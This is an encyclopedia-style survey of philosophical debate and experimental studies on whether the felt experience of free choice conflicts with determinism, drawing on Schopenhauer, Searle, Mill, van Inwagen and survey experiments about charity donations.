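# The experience of free will and of causing one's own actions, and whether it conflicts with determinism

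## Feeling free and being undetermined

When people make a choice, several options usually seem open to them, and which one they take seems up to them. Philosophers call this the experience of free will and count it as part of the wider *experience of agency*, which is what it is like to deliberate, decide and act, as distinct from what a person believes about doing so. They disagree about whether the experience of free will conflicts with determinism, roughly the idea that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, people who feel able to go either way may be mistaken every time they choose. Whether they are depends on what exactly they feel, which philosophers also dispute.

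Honma and Inarimori's *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2025), which surveys the subject and its methodological problems, starts with a person wondering whether to buy a book on sale. She ignores her age and what she had for lunch, considers the price, her budget and how much the book interests her, and makes up her mind. While she is thinking, buying the book and leaving it both seem possible. This description of her experience leaves open its *accuracy conditions*, which are what the world must be like for the experience to be correct. Seeing an apple on a table, for example, is accurate if there is an apple on the table, and anyone can state that condition without knowing whether an apple is there. Whether the world meets the condition is a further question, which in her case may be better answered through physics or neuroscience than by the book buyer herself.

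Quick arguments on both sides leave out a premise. "I feel undetermined, so I am" needs the premise that the feeling is accurate, and "Determinism is true, so the feeling is an illusion" needs the premise that determinism would make the feeling false.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on free will states the same idea in terms of possible worlds, saying that any two deterministic worlds with the same past and the same laws have the same future. So if the book buyer lives in a deterministic world and buys the book, she also buys it in every deterministic world with the same laws and the same history up to that moment.

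Even if determinism is true, her interest in the book and her worry about money can be among the causes of what she does, and she might have walked away if the book had cost more. A fatalist, by contrast, holds that she would end up with the book whatever else happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that deterministic laws could govern a world in which nothing is fated, and that some events could be fated even if deterministic laws don't bring them about.

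*Compatibilists* hold that free will can exist if determinism is true, and *incompatibilists* hold that it cannot. Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false. *Libertarians* (in a non-political sense) are incompatibilists who think that people have free will, and who therefore reject determinism. *Sceptics* about free will think that people lack it. Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, note that very few sceptics reach this view by arguing for determinism. Some argue that a purely physical world has no room for the powers libertarians want, and others that the libertarian idea of freedom makes no sense in any world. Refuting determinism would therefore not prove libertarians right. They need the indeterminism to occur at the right point in a person's decision-making, and many of them need more than that.

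The best-known case for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. The conclusion is that our present acts are not up to us either. Many compatibilists answer by asking what "up to us" means.

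### Leeway, source and epistemic openness

Free will has two common meanings, and people seem to experience both. One is *leeway*, being able to do something other than what one does, and the other is *source*, being the one who brings the action about.

Leeway and source each come in a stronger and a weaker version. In the strong version of leeway, the book buyer could have left the book on the shelf even with the laws of nature and everything up to that moment, including her thoughts, exactly as they were. Determinism rules that out. In the weaker version, she could have left it in the sense that she would have if she had wanted to, which is compatible with determinism. In the strong version of source, the purchase began with her in a way that nothing earlier had settled. Some add that the person, rather than events inside the person, causes the action, a view called agent causation. In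 the weaker version, the purchase came from her own beliefs, desires and reasoning, whatever caused them.

A thought experiment of the kind Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 shows how someone might be the source of an action without having leeway. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for one candidate, the device would make him vote for the other. Jones decides by himself to vote for the candidate the surgeon prefers, so the device does nothing. Many philosophers conclude that Jones is the source of his vote even though he had no leeway. Critics reply that if his earlier inclinations did not determine his decision, he still had some leeway. Even if the critics are right, the example makes clear that being the source of an action and having leeway are different concepts.

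*Epistemic openness* is easily confused with leeway. An option is epistemically open to a person if it is consistent with everything that person knows or believes. For someone holding a sealed envelope with an exam result inside, passing and failing are both open in this sense, although the result is already on the paper and they can do nothing about it. The book buyer is in a partly similar position. Until she decides, she does not know what she will do, so both options are epistemically open to her, even if the state of the world long ago has already excluded one of them. Somebody who says "I felt that I could go either way" may be reporting leeway in the strong sense, leeway in the weak sense, or only that they did not yet know what they would do. Only leeway in the strong sense conflicts with determinism.

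### A view about the feeling and a view about free will

Deery and Nahmias call an experience of agency *libertarian* if it could be accurate only in a world where determinism is false. The label is a little unfortunate, since a person can have libertarian experiences without being a libertarian about free will. Whether free will requires indeterminism is a separate question from whether the experience of agency must be inaccurate without it, and any combination of answers is a possible position.

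| | The experience would be inaccurate in a determined world | The experience could be accurate in a determined world |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | People in a determined world could be free, though not in quite the way it feels to them. | People in a determined world could be free, and right to feel so. |
| Incompatibilism | People in a determined world would lack free will, and their experience would mislead them. | People in a determined world would lack free will, though determinism would not make their experience wrong. |

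*Agentive Phenomenology*, by Mylopoulos and Shepherd, distinguishes "philosophical" from "phenomenological" compatibilists, and someone can be the first without being the second. Adolf Grünbaum was both. In 1952 he wrote that the feeling of freedom reveals only that we acted on our strongest desire and could have acted otherwise with a different motive. Oisín Deery has developed a position for compatibilists who grant that the experience is libertarian, on which it might also have a second, less demanding kind of accuracy that is compatible with determinism.

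Incompatibilism pairs naturally with the view that the experience of free will is libertarian, and both sceptics and libertarians hold this combination. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, thinks the argument against ultimate moral responsibility is very strong, but also thinks that the experience of choice gives many people a conviction of absolute responsibility that no argument changes. The remaining combination, incompatibilism with an experience that is compatible with determinism, looks odd but has at least one prominent defender, Derk Pereboom. He is a sceptic who holds that the kind of free will that matters for blame is incompatible with determinism, but according to Honma and Inarimori, he also argues that people can experience their decisions as both causally determined and their own.

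Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, argues that an experience of being undetermined would not help show that free will requires indeterminism. Suppose the book buyer experiences her choice as undetermined, and she is right. It follows only that she made an undetermined choice. Most compatibilists up to the middle of the twentieth century would have objected, because they thought that free will required determinism. Many of their successors think free will can exist with or without determinism, so they can accept her report without changing their minds. To support libertarianism, the experience would have to present indeterminism as *necessary* for freedom, and it is hard to imagine a feeling with that content. Libertarians also do not have to base their view on the feeling. O'Connor, in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, offers an account of our belief in freedom that does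 not rely heavily on first-person experience, although he has elsewhere described the experience of deciding in thoroughly libertarian terms.

Honma and Inarimori see a closer connection. They write that if the experience conflicts with determinism, that is an initial reason to favour an incompatibilist understanding of free will, because people arguably form their ordinary idea of free will from what choosing feels like. This is compatible with most of what Capes says. He is right that the feeling does not entail the theory, but philosophers could still learn from it what people mean by "free will", if the meaning comes from the feeling. That claim about how people acquire the concept needs its own evidence.

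### One feeling in two worlds

Two imaginary book buyers, Anna and Beth, have exactly the same thoughts, hesitate for the same few seconds and buy the same book. Both feel that they could have chosen not to buy it. In Anna's world, the past and the laws of nature fixed the purchase, whereas in Beth's they left it open until the last moment. The feeling they share is accurate only for Beth if it is libertarian, but it may be accurate for both if it is a feeling of leeway in the weak sense. Either way, neither woman can discover which world she is in by attending to the feeling more closely, since both would find the same thing.

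Spinoza thought that people believe themselves free because they are aware of their actions and unaware of the causes. Pereboom concludes from this that our decisions would feel just as they do now if causes we know nothing about determined them. Carl Hempel gave the example of a timid man who stands up to make a speech because a hypnotist has told him to, and who honestly reports that he felt completely free.

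In terms of probability, an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is likelier on one of them than on the other. With D for determinism and F for the feeling, the rule is:

odds of D given F = prior odds of D × (probability of F if D is true ÷ probability of F if D is false)

If the feeling of freedom is equally likely whether or not choices are determined, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the feeling does not change the odds of determinism. To treat the feeling as evidence against determinism, one would need a reason to think it is more likely when choices are undetermined, and introspection cannot provide that reason.

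Capes, following Keith Lehrer's 1960 reply to Hempel, objects to concluding too much from such examples, because the mere possibility of error does not cancel evidence. Sight can also deceive us, yet we still treat seeing what looks like an apple as a reason to believe an apple is there. Unlike the timid man, most of us have no particular reason to suspect a hypnotist. So the feeling of freedom gives some support to the belief that we have free will, though later evidence could defeat that support. Capes adds that the feeling need not support everything that follows from this belief. Similarly, an animal's looking like a zebra is evidence that it is a zebra, but not evidence that it isn't a mule with painted stripes.

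This is a fair defence of trusting the feeling in general, but it is weaker than it looks for a libertarian. We can ignore painted mules largely because they are rare, and nobody knows how rare determined choices are. Capes answers that there is no compelling evidence for determinism about human action, but that lack of evidence does not make determinism as far-fetched as a painted mule. A compatibilist can more easily defend trusting the feeling, since on that view Anna may be as free as Beth.

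### How much an experience can contain

All of this assumes that an experience can have something like "I am free" or "nothing has settled this yet" as its content, which philosophers dispute. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (Bayne, 2008) contrasts two views. On the *sparse* view, the experience of agency presents a person as acting, in control and making an effort, and little else. On the *rich* view, it can present more, perhaps including that one acts freely. The same dispute exists about vision. Some philosophers think that we strictly see only an apple's colours and shape, and judge that it is an apple. Others think that we see it as an apple.

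Bayne sympathises with the rich view but leaves open whether people experience their choices as undetermined. People do seem to experience causes, as when they see a bat send a ball flying, so perhaps they can also experience the absence of a cause. But the book buyer's experience would have to rule out her desires, her brain states and every other physical fact as determining causes to present her purchase as undetermined, and it is hard to see how a feeling could do that. Richard Holton, whom Capes quotes, says of an experience of not being causally determined that he has "no idea how that could be the content of an experience".

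Those who defend libertarian content can avoid this problem, because the accuracy of an experience can depend on determinism being false even if the experience doesn't present determinism. Capes cites Sims, who argues that people often experience more than one future as physically possible. Determinism allows only one, so the experience would be wrong in a determined world even though it isn't about laws or causes. This seems the most promising version of the claim that experience has libertarian content, but it still requires that people experience futures as *physically* possible, and not just as possible for all they know.

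An experience with rich content can be wrong about more than one with sparse content. As Bayne remarks, "the more you say, the more you can be wrong about". He separates superficial errors, in which whatever produces the experience sometimes malfunctions, from deep errors, in which it produces false experiences even when it works normally. If ordinary experience is libertarian and people lack libertarian freedom, the error is deep, and Deery and Nahmias conclude that we may be under an illusion for nearly all of our waking lives. If the content is sparse, there is no such illusion. On this view, the book buyer feels that she is acting and in control, both of which can be true in a determined world. Anything she says about being undetermined comes from her beliefs or from a theory.

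A possibility between these does not fit the table above. Her experience may present her choice simply as *free*, without specifying what freedom requires. Capes compares this with seeing an apple. An apple must have a certain genetic structure, and although nobody sees the genes, the sight is accurate only if the thing has them. Similarly, a feeling of being free would be accurate only if she met the actual conditions for freedom, whatever they are. Her feeling is false in a determined world if incompatibilists are right about those conditions, but it may be true there if compatibilists are right. For an experience with this content, the two views are no longer independent, because one has to settle what free will is before one can say whether the feeling conflicts with determinism.

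It is hard to establish the content of people's experiences by assertion, and Mylopoulos and Shepherd complain that libertarians usually just assert that theirs is libertarian. They suggest asking what sort of state the feeling is, such as a thought or something attached to images of the actions one might take. A thought can easily have the content "nothing has fixed what I will do." But if the feeling is only a thought, then in a determined world the mistake would lie in what people think about their choices, and their experience of choosing could still be accurate.

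## Schopenhauer's man after work and the feeling that one could do otherwise

In April 1837 Arthur Schopenhauer saw a prize competition announced in a literary journal. The Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences wanted to know whether self-consciousness can prove that the human will is free. He answered that it cannot, and in January 1839 the Society gave him a gold medal. His essay forms the first half of his book *The Two Fundamental Problems of Ethics* (1841).

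Its best-known passage, which Janaway (2012) quotes at length in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, describes a man standing in the street at six in the evening, after work. He tells himself that he can go for a walk, to the club or to the theatre, climb the tower to see the sunset, or call on one friend or another. He can even run out of the gate into the wide world and never come back. He thinks that all of this is entirely up to him, and yet that he is going home to his wife just as freely.

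Schopenhauer compares the man to water in a pond. If water could speak, it might say that it can throw up high waves, rush downhill, plunge over a fall, rise as a jet or boil away, but is lying still of its own free will. Water can do all these things, but it can do each one only when a particular cause occurs, such as a storm or a fire, and then it must. Schopenhauer thinks the same is true of the man going to the theatre.

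The comparison makes people look more passive than Schopenhauer thought they were. In his view, thoughts and perceptions are causes too, and a belief formed ten years ago can cause an action today. So the man's thinking about his evening may help cause him to go home. But Schopenhauer holds that such causes necessitate their effects as strictly as heat makes water boil. The comparison illustrates this claim but does not support it, so he gives two arguments for it. Following Kant, he argues that we know independently of experience that every event has a necessitating cause. He also argues that there is no break in nature between stones and people where necessity could stop. Libertarians can reject both arguments, but his answer to the Society does not depend on them, because it concerns only what the man can find out by examining himself.

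### "I can do what I will"

If someone asks the man how he knows he is free, Schopenhauer expects him to answer, "I can do what I will." He turns left if he wills to turn left and right if he wills to turn right, provided that nobody is holding him and he isn't paralysed or drugged. Janaway points out that Hobbes and Hume meant much the same by liberty. Schopenhauer agrees that people know this about themselves, but it is knowledge of how their actions follow from their will, and the Society had asked about the will itself. The man would have turned right if he had willed to, but this does not settle whether he could have willed to.

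When asked what his willing depends on, the man says that it depends only on himself and that he can will what he wills. Schopenhauer thinks the man then has nothing more to report. Talking about willing one's own willing is like talking about "an I of his I", and adds nothing to the first answer. The man has found no cause that necessitates his will, but he has not ruled out that one exists.

### Two descriptions of the feeling

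Many libertarians think that the man would find more if he paid closer attention. Deery and Nahmias count Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1788, among those who take the experience of choosing to be libertarian and treat it as evidence. C. A. Campbell, who confined free will to moral conflicts, reported in 1951 an irresistible belief that he could choose between two open possibilities "here and now, quite absolutely". Keith Lehrer said in 1960 that the incompatibilist accurately described what he himself found by introspection, and that he could not believe others found anything different. John Searle gave the most exact version in 1984, writing that in normal action we have the conviction, "valid or invalid", that we could be doing something else right now with all other conditions the same. If Searle is right, the man walking home feels that he could turn round even with his tiredness, his fondness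 for his wife and everything else unchanged, a possibility that determinism rules out.

Even a libertarian might leave some options off the man's list. In a passage from 1995 that Honma and Inarimori quote, Timothy O'Connor describes deciding whether to go for a walk on a cool autumn evening. He says some actions are conceivable but not "genuine" possibilities for him, given his mood, desires and long-standing intentions. Within these limits, what he does seems to be up to him. Schopenhauer's man can imagine leaving for good, but if he is happily married, he may not feel able to do it that evening.

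John Stuart Mill denied that the feeling has anything to do with unchanged conditions. *Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols, 2013) quotes his example of someone who considers murder and decides against it. Mill asks in what sense this person is conscious that they could have chosen the crime, and answers that they could have only if they had desired it more than they abhorred it. He says that when we imagine having acted differently, we always imagine having known or wanted something different. Adolf Grünbaum gives a similar account, on which a different motive would have led to a different action. On this view, Schopenhauer's man feels that he would have gone to the theatre if he had felt more like going.

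Mill and Searle may not be describing the same thing. Searle is writing about what people feel while they act, and Mill about what they think when they look back. Their examples also differ. Few people feel that they might commit a murder while abhorring it as much as ever, but a man with no strong preference between the club and the theatre may well feel that he could go to either without any change in what he wants. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) warn in *The Phenomenology of Free Will* that philosophers' theories probably influence how they describe their experience. It is suspicious that Campbell, a libertarian, and Mill, a compatibilist, each found an experience that fitted his own theory.

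David Hume is an exception to this pattern. He was a compatibilist who defined liberty as a power to act or not to act as the will determines, so it would have suited him to say that people experience only this power. Yet he wrote in 1739 that people have a false experience of "the liberty of indifference", an old name for a will that nothing necessitates. Hume agrees with Searle about what people feel and with Mill about what freedom is. His testimony carries some weight because it is inconvenient for him, since he has to say that people are mistaken about their own choices in ordinary circumstances and Mill does not.

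If the experience is false, something should explain why people have it. The usual explanation is Spinoza's, that people are conscious of their actions and ignorant of the causes. Baron d'Holbach, quoted in Arıkan's *Experience and Free Will* (2016), compares a man who thinks himself free to a fly that settles on the pole of a heavy carriage and congratulates itself on steering. But ignorance of causes cannot be the whole explanation. People seldom know what made a particular tune come into their heads, and they do not feel that they freely chose it. Capes objects similarly that many people would believe in free will less firmly, or not at all, if they lost the feeling of freedom while remaining just as ignorant of the causes of their actions. Spinoza's explanation also needs an account of what is special about choosing.

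### Not feeling determined and feeling undetermined

Terence Horgan, a compatibilist, thinks that the libertarian description results from a slip between two statements, which Deery and Nahmias set out roughly as follows:

(a) My experience does not present my behaviour as determined by my earlier states.

(b) My experience presents my behaviour as not determined by my earlier states.

Schopenhauer's man can confirm (a) by attending to what he feels, because he notices nothing that makes him go home. But (b) does not follow from (a). A photograph of the front of a house does not show the back door as locked, but that does not mean it shows the door as unlocked. Horgan argues that people who assert (b) either infer it from (a) or confuse the two. He admits he is somewhat tempted to think that his own experience is libertarian. He also holds, based on his general theory of introspection, that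 nobody could establish (b) by introspection even if it were true.

Failing to notice something is a good reason to think it isn't there if you would have noticed it, as with an elephant in a small, well-lit room. So (a) would be a good reason to believe that nothing determined the man's choice if he would have noticed anything that did. According to O'Connor, Shaun Nichols has suggested that people reason in this way, assuming that they can introspect every influence on their decisions. Arıkan follows Caruso, in *Consciousness and Free Will*, in finding the same assumption behind the libertarian's appeal to introspection. The assumption is a bad one, since nobody can introspect the activity of their own neurons. O'Connor doubts that people infer their belief in this way, because it is so widespread and so bound up with holding one another responsible, and Nichols concedes that there is no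 direct evidence that they do. Even if Nichols is right, the inference gives people only a belief that nothing determined the choice, not an experience of the kind that (b) describes.

Richard Holton (2006) argues in *The Act of Choice* that a person's prior beliefs and desires do not determine what they choose. People often need to choose because they cannot work out which option is best. Schopenhauer's man might consider everything he wants and believes about the club and the theatre, find that it doesn't settle the matter, and have to pick one. He could then easily conclude that nothing settled it. But his beliefs and desires are only some of the things that could determine his choice, so it can be undetermined by them and still determined by the complete state of the world. Holton therefore fits his account of choice into compatibilism. He also complains, in words that Arıkan quotes,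 that libertarians in their argument credit "vulgar experience" with philosophical properties that perhaps nobody could experience. The phrase comes from Anthony Collins, who asked why free will should need so much philosophy if it were a plain fact that everybody felt.

Arıkan also argues that anyone who can feel that a voluntary action is undetermined should be able to feel that an involuntary one is determined, yet people cannot tell from the experience of breathing whether earlier events determine it. This argument is suggestive at best, because people hardly notice ordinary breathing, and those who hold their breath for as long as they can do feel something forcing them to inhale. If they can feel forced, perhaps they can also feel that nothing is forcing them. That would still fall short of (b), because a cause can determine what someone does without their feeling forced.

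Incompatibilists can accept the distinction between (a) and (b) and reply that (b) is true. They would say they notice the second feeling when they attend to what choosing is like, and don't infer it. O'Connor gives what is probably the best version of this reply. He grants that determinism is too sophisticated a concept to figure explicitly in everyone's experience. He suggests that people instead experience a power to go either way, and so to settle what their motives leave unsettled, which they could have only if their choices were not determined. He finds this plausible, but calls it controversial and hard to adjudicate.

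Whether O'Connor's description conflicts with determinism depends on what "power" means in it. A compatibilist can agree, as Holton does, that the man's motives do not settle where he goes, and can also agree that the man settles it by choosing, whatever caused his choice. For a conflict, the man must feel that he could use his power either way with *everything* else the same, as Searle says. But he can only consciously hold fixed the conditions he knows about, such as the weather, his tiredness and his wish to see his wife. Even in a determined world, he might have gone to the club with all of those the same, if some unnoticed state of his brain had been different. His feeling conflicts with determinism only if it covers the unnoticed conditions too. It may, but it is hard to see how he could tell whether it does by attending to it.

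### The conditional reading of "could have done otherwise"

Mill's and Grünbaum's description of the feeling matches an analysis of ability that G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 and A. J. Ayer and P. H. Nowell-Smith took up in the 1950s. On this analysis, "He could have gone to the theatre" means that he would have gone if he had willed or tried to. Honma and Inarimori point out that such a statement can be true in a determined world. Given the past and the laws of nature, the man was not going to will to go to the theatre, but it can still be true that he would have gone if he had willed it.

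Schopenhauer's water has similar abilities, since it would boil if someone heated it, but nobody thinks this makes it free. Defenders of the conditional analysis can answer that water has no will, and that the abilities that matter are those a creature exercises by willing. The standard objection is therefore about people who have a will but cannot use it in a certain way. Suppose another man is so terrified of open country that he cannot bring himself even to try to leave the town. His legs are fine and the gate is open. If he had willed to leave, he would have left, so on the conditional analysis he could have left. But it seems obvious that he could not, because he was unable to will it.

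This objection applies Schopenhauer's distinction between doing and willing to a later theory. Compatibilists can't answer it by adding that the terrified man could have willed to leave if he had willed to will it, since the same question arises about that further act of will. They do better to add a condition about how the will responds to reasons. The man on his way home would have wanted to go to the theatre if a friend had offered him a ticket, whereas no offer would have made the terrified man want to leave. This difference explains why only the first man seems free, but incompatibilists will reply that in a determined world neither man could have willed anything else in his actual circumstances.

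The objection is that the conditional fails as an account of what people *can* do, but it might still describe all that they feel. The case of the terrified man makes this doubtful too, because he may know that he would get through the gate if he tried and still not feel that leaving is open to him. Capes gives a real example. When he grabs his small child, who is about to run into traffic, letting the child go does not seem to him a genuine option, though he would presumably have let go if he had willed to. If Capes is right, the feeling that one could do otherwise includes more than the thought that one would if one willed to. Horgan, however, thinks that some sense of having an option survives even in emergencies.

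The conditional may leave out epistemic openness, which is the agent's not yet knowing what he will do. Schopenhauer's man does not know where he will go until he makes up his mind, whereas Capes may have no doubt about what he is going to do as he reaches for his child. Epistemic openness is compatible with determinism, so the extra element need not be libertarian.

### Introspection as evidence for libertarianism

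Libertarians who rely on the feeling need it to be accurate as well as libertarian. Capes takes from Oisín Deery a reconstruction of their argument, which Deery attributes to Reid, Campbell and O'Connor among others:

1. Our experience of freedom is presumably accurate.
2. It has libertarian content.
3. If it has libertarian content, it is accurate only if libertarianism is true.
4. So libertarianism is presumably true.

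Horgan and Holton give reasons to doubt that the experience has libertarian content. Capes rejects step 3, arguing that an undetermined choice does not show that freedom *requires* indeterminism. Peter van Inwagen's objection, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), would apply even if the other steps were sound. He believes in free will and thinks determinism excludes it, but he denies that anyone can discover free will by introspection.

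Van Inwagen imagines that Martians put a tiny device into every human brain at birth. The device contains a programme for the person's whole life and causes them to make every decision as the programme prescribes. He reasons that if people could find out by introspection that they had free will, they could also find out by introspection that they had no such device. Obviously they can't, so introspection cannot show them that they are free.

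Guillon (2013), in *Van Inwagen on introspected freedom*, makes two replies. The first, like Lehrer's reply to Hempel, compares introspection with sight. A sceptic could similarly argue that we can't know by looking that a table is there, because we can't tell by looking that we are not dreaming. According to Capes, Guillon holds that whatever answers this sceptic will also answer van Inwagen. The second reply is that van Inwagen is inconsistent, because he defends the existence of free will by reflecting on morality. If people are free, their decisions do not come from Martian devices, but moral reflection can no more detect a device than introspection can. Van Inwagen himself compares the determinist's objection to belief in freedom with scepticism about the senses, and rejects both. It is hard to see why a defender of introspection may not do the same.

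Capes extends the comparison by imagining a different device, which moves people's bodies directly, so that their beliefs and intentions have no effect and they never really act. Introspection could not detect this device either. By van Inwagen's reasoning, Capes's experience of typing a sentence would therefore not support his belief that he is typing one. He finds this implausible.

These replies succeed against the claim that introspection is worthless as evidence about freedom. They give less support to libertarianism, because the comparison with perception only entitles people to trust an experience about what it presents. The experience of Schopenhauer's man gives him some reason to believe that his choice was undetermined if it is of the kind that (b) describes, but not if he has only failed to notice any determining cause.

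Janaway finds a difficulty in Schopenhauer that resembles the inconsistency Guillon finds in van Inwagen. Schopenhauer thinks that people are wrong if they feel that nothing necessitates their actions, but right to feel responsible. Janaway asks why we should trust the second feeling but not the first. Schopenhauer answers that people are really responsible for their character, from which their actions follow necessarily. The feeling of responsibility can then be correct, but as a feeling about character, whereas most people would say they feel responsible for their actions.

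Anyone who bases the belief in freedom on the feeling of freedom also makes several empirical assumptions, which O'Connor lists. The feeling must occur in all cultures, and there is some evidence that it does, though not enough to be sure. It must be the source of the belief in freedom, though it could instead be a product of that belief or of a belief in moral responsibility. It must be reliably connected with making choices, much as sight is with the things in front of our eyes. And since people feel only their own freedom, they must assume that others are like them to infer that others are free too. O'Connor thinks no evidence has seriously damaged any of these assumptions, but that they are much less evident than the corresponding ones about the senses.

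He therefore prefers to treat the belief in freedom as a starting point for dealing with other people, just as scientists start from the belief that nature is orderly. On this view, people may reasonably believe they are free whatever Schopenhauer's man felt in the street. They would still need something like the Consequence Argument to show that their freedom requires indeterminism.

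## Two charities and what people report about their own choices

Searle and Mill each claimed to describe what people in general feel, and each relied mainly on his own introspection. In 2004 Nahmias and Morris, with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner, put the matter to 96 students in introductory philosophy classes who had not yet studied free will. They asked the students to imagine, or if possible remember, making a tough decision between two alternatives and then thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise." The students picked the best description of what they would have in mind:

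- A: they could have chosen otherwise even with everything exactly the same at the moment of choice (35% of students)
- B: they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind (62%)
- C: neither of these (3%)

Option A is Searle's description. It expresses leeway in the strong sense, which Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, call the unconditional ability to do otherwise. Option B is close to Mill's. Nahmias and Morris presented the survey as a pilot and saw no clear consensus in the answers, but they were surprised that a majority chose B, because it makes the person sound rather passive. They also mention that a libertarian could reply that students who chose B may have assumed the "something" was under their control, so that they could have called a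 different consideration to mind with everything else the same. In that case their answers would not count against Searle.

The same researchers asked 33 people about a remark by the philosopher J. L. Austin. After missing a short putt, Austin said he could have holed it, and insisted that he meant in conditions exactly as they were. Of those asked, 24% understood the sentence that way. Another 43% took it to mean that they could have made the putt if something had been different, and 24% that they sometimes make such putts and sometimes miss. Missing a putt isn't a choice, but the answers suggest that people use "could have" in several ways, so it is risky to infer a feeling from the phrase.

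### The charity experiment

Deery and colleagues thought the 2004 survey had not tested the feeling itself. It told students to think that they could have chosen otherwise, so some of them may have been considering decisions that had never felt open. It also asked about past choices, after the feeling had gone. The researchers also doubted that students understood "exactly the same" as intended. Tough decisions add a complication, as with Martin Luther, who supposedly refused to renounce his writings with the words "Here I stand. I can do no other." He might have chosen option B, meaning that he would have acted differently only if his reasons had been different, and still have felt that the choice was up to him.

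In their main experiment, the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave participants 50 cents to donate and actually made the donations. One group chose between two foundations that protect endangered trees, which the researchers identified by Latin names that few people would know. Another group chose between one of the tree charities and a charity for children with cancer. A third group only imagined choosing between the two tree charities.

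Before participants chose a charity, the researchers asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that it felt as if they could choose either one. Only those who answered 5 or more continued. The researchers then taught them about determinism, calling it "causal completeness" to avoid any associations of the usual word. It was defined as the view that everything that happens, including every decision, is fully caused by what happened before it, back to the beginning of the universe. In one of their examples, if the past were replayed up to Barack Obama's choice of running mate, including everything in his mind, he would choose Joe Biden again.

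Two true-or-false questions tested whether people had understood causal completeness. The first was whether, if causal completeness is true, Mount St Helens would have erupted in 1980 even without the earthquake that the researchers had given as the cause. Anyone who said yes was confusing determinism with fatalism. The second was whether, if Obama decides next week to have soda with dinner, earlier events will mean that he has to make that decision. Anyone who said no took causal completeness to be a weaker claim than it is. When people answered wrongly, the researchers explained the mistake and asked a similar question. They excluded anyone who got that wrong too.

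For the compatibility question, the researchers reminded the remaining participants that they had felt able to choose either charity, and asked how strongly they agreed that, if causal completeness is true, "I couldn't really have chosen differently than I did". Answers above 4 counted as incompatibilist.

They had used the same procedure in an earlier study about steering a sled left or right at a fork in a snowy path. Some people imagined approaching the fork, and others imagined having approached it many years ago. A later study used two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. One group reported whether it felt as if they could choose either button, and another group reported whether it felt as if they did not know which button paid.

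| Choice | Completed | Agreed with the first statement | Passed the training | Mean answer to the compatibility question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled, imagined in the present | 33 | 31 | 27 | 4.93 |
| Sled, imagined in the past | 49 | 47 | 45 | 5.24 |
| Two tree charities, imagined | 42 | 38 | 35 | 5.60 |
| Two tree charities, real money | 42 | 39 | 37 | 5.78 |
| Tree or cancer charity, real money | 50 | 43 | 40 | 5.85 |
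| Two buttons, able to choose either | 47 | 44 | 41 | 5.34 |
| Two buttons, not knowing which pays | 44 | 39 | 38 | 2.66 |

The three studies began with 84, 155 and 106 people. The researchers excluded 2, 21 and 15 of them because they had not finished or, in the later two studies, had recently taken a very similar survey. Each mean differs from the midpoint of 4 by more than chance would easily explain. Neither real money nor the moral weight of the cancer charity made a detectable difference. Among people offered the cancer charity, 90% chose it.

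Deery and colleagues conclude that Searle and other libertarians describe the feeling correctly, and that Mill and Grünbaum do not. Because the feeling could be mistaken, they do not conclude that choices are undetermined.

### Why the two results differ

The difference between remembered and present choices probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Deery and colleagues predicted that people would give less incompatibilist answers about a past choice than about a present one, but the two sled groups did not differ significantly. The difficulty of the choice could matter more. The students in 2004 thought about tough decisions, whereas few people find it hard to choose between two unfamiliar trees. Even the cancer charity seems to have been an easy choice for most.

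The studies differ mainly in their questions. In 2004 the students chose between two descriptions of what they meant, and nobody mentioned determinism. In 2013 people used their own understanding of "can", learned what determinism is, and then judged whether it left them able to choose differently.

A person can give the majority answer to both questions without changing their mind. A student may choose option B because she means that she would have decided differently if she had wanted something else. She then learns that, according to causal completeness, everything before her decision, including what she wanted, led her to decide as she did. Asked whether she could really have chosen differently, she may well say no, because nothing before her decision was actually different. But her original feeling that she could have chosen otherwise if she had wanted to would still be accurate in a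 determined world.

Two reviewers raised a related worry with Deery and colleagues. Participants were told in training that determined events "had to happen", so they may have understood "couldn't" in that sense when they answered the compatibility question, even if they had meant something different by "can" when they reported the feeling. The researchers reply that the question referred back to the feeling, and that the sled study produced the same result with different wording. In that study, people imagined making a present choice and said whether causal completeness would mean that "there is something mistaken about how that decision felt to me".

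That wording is closer to what philosophers disagree about, but only 27 people answered it, and their mean of 4.93 is the lowest of the six groups that reported being able to go either way. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the answers varied widely, and some must have been at or below the midpoint. The other sled group judged whether what they had *said* would be mistaken in some way, which is not quite a question about a feeling. The higher means all come from the wording that the reviewers questioned. So the evidence is fairly good that people think determinism would prevent them from choosing differently, but weaker that they think it would make their experience wrong.

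Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who led the two opposing studies, later reviewed the evidence together. They call it extremely limited and think it offers some support to both sides. They add that if people report libertarian experiences for even some of their choices, compatibilists have to explain those reports rather than simply deny that the experience seems libertarian.

### Thinking about determinism and misunderstanding it

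Honma, Inarimori and Kengo Miyazono raise three objections to the 2013 experiments. One is that people interpreted their experience only after a lesson on determinism, which may have made them uneasy or raised their standard for what counts as being able to choose. The experience they described might therefore differ from what they ordinarily feel. Such a lesson is hard to avoid, because people can't judge whether a feeling fits with determinism without knowing what determinism is. But researchers could ask people to choose between descriptions like those of 2004 during a real choice, before any lesson, and then see whether their answers change after the lesson.

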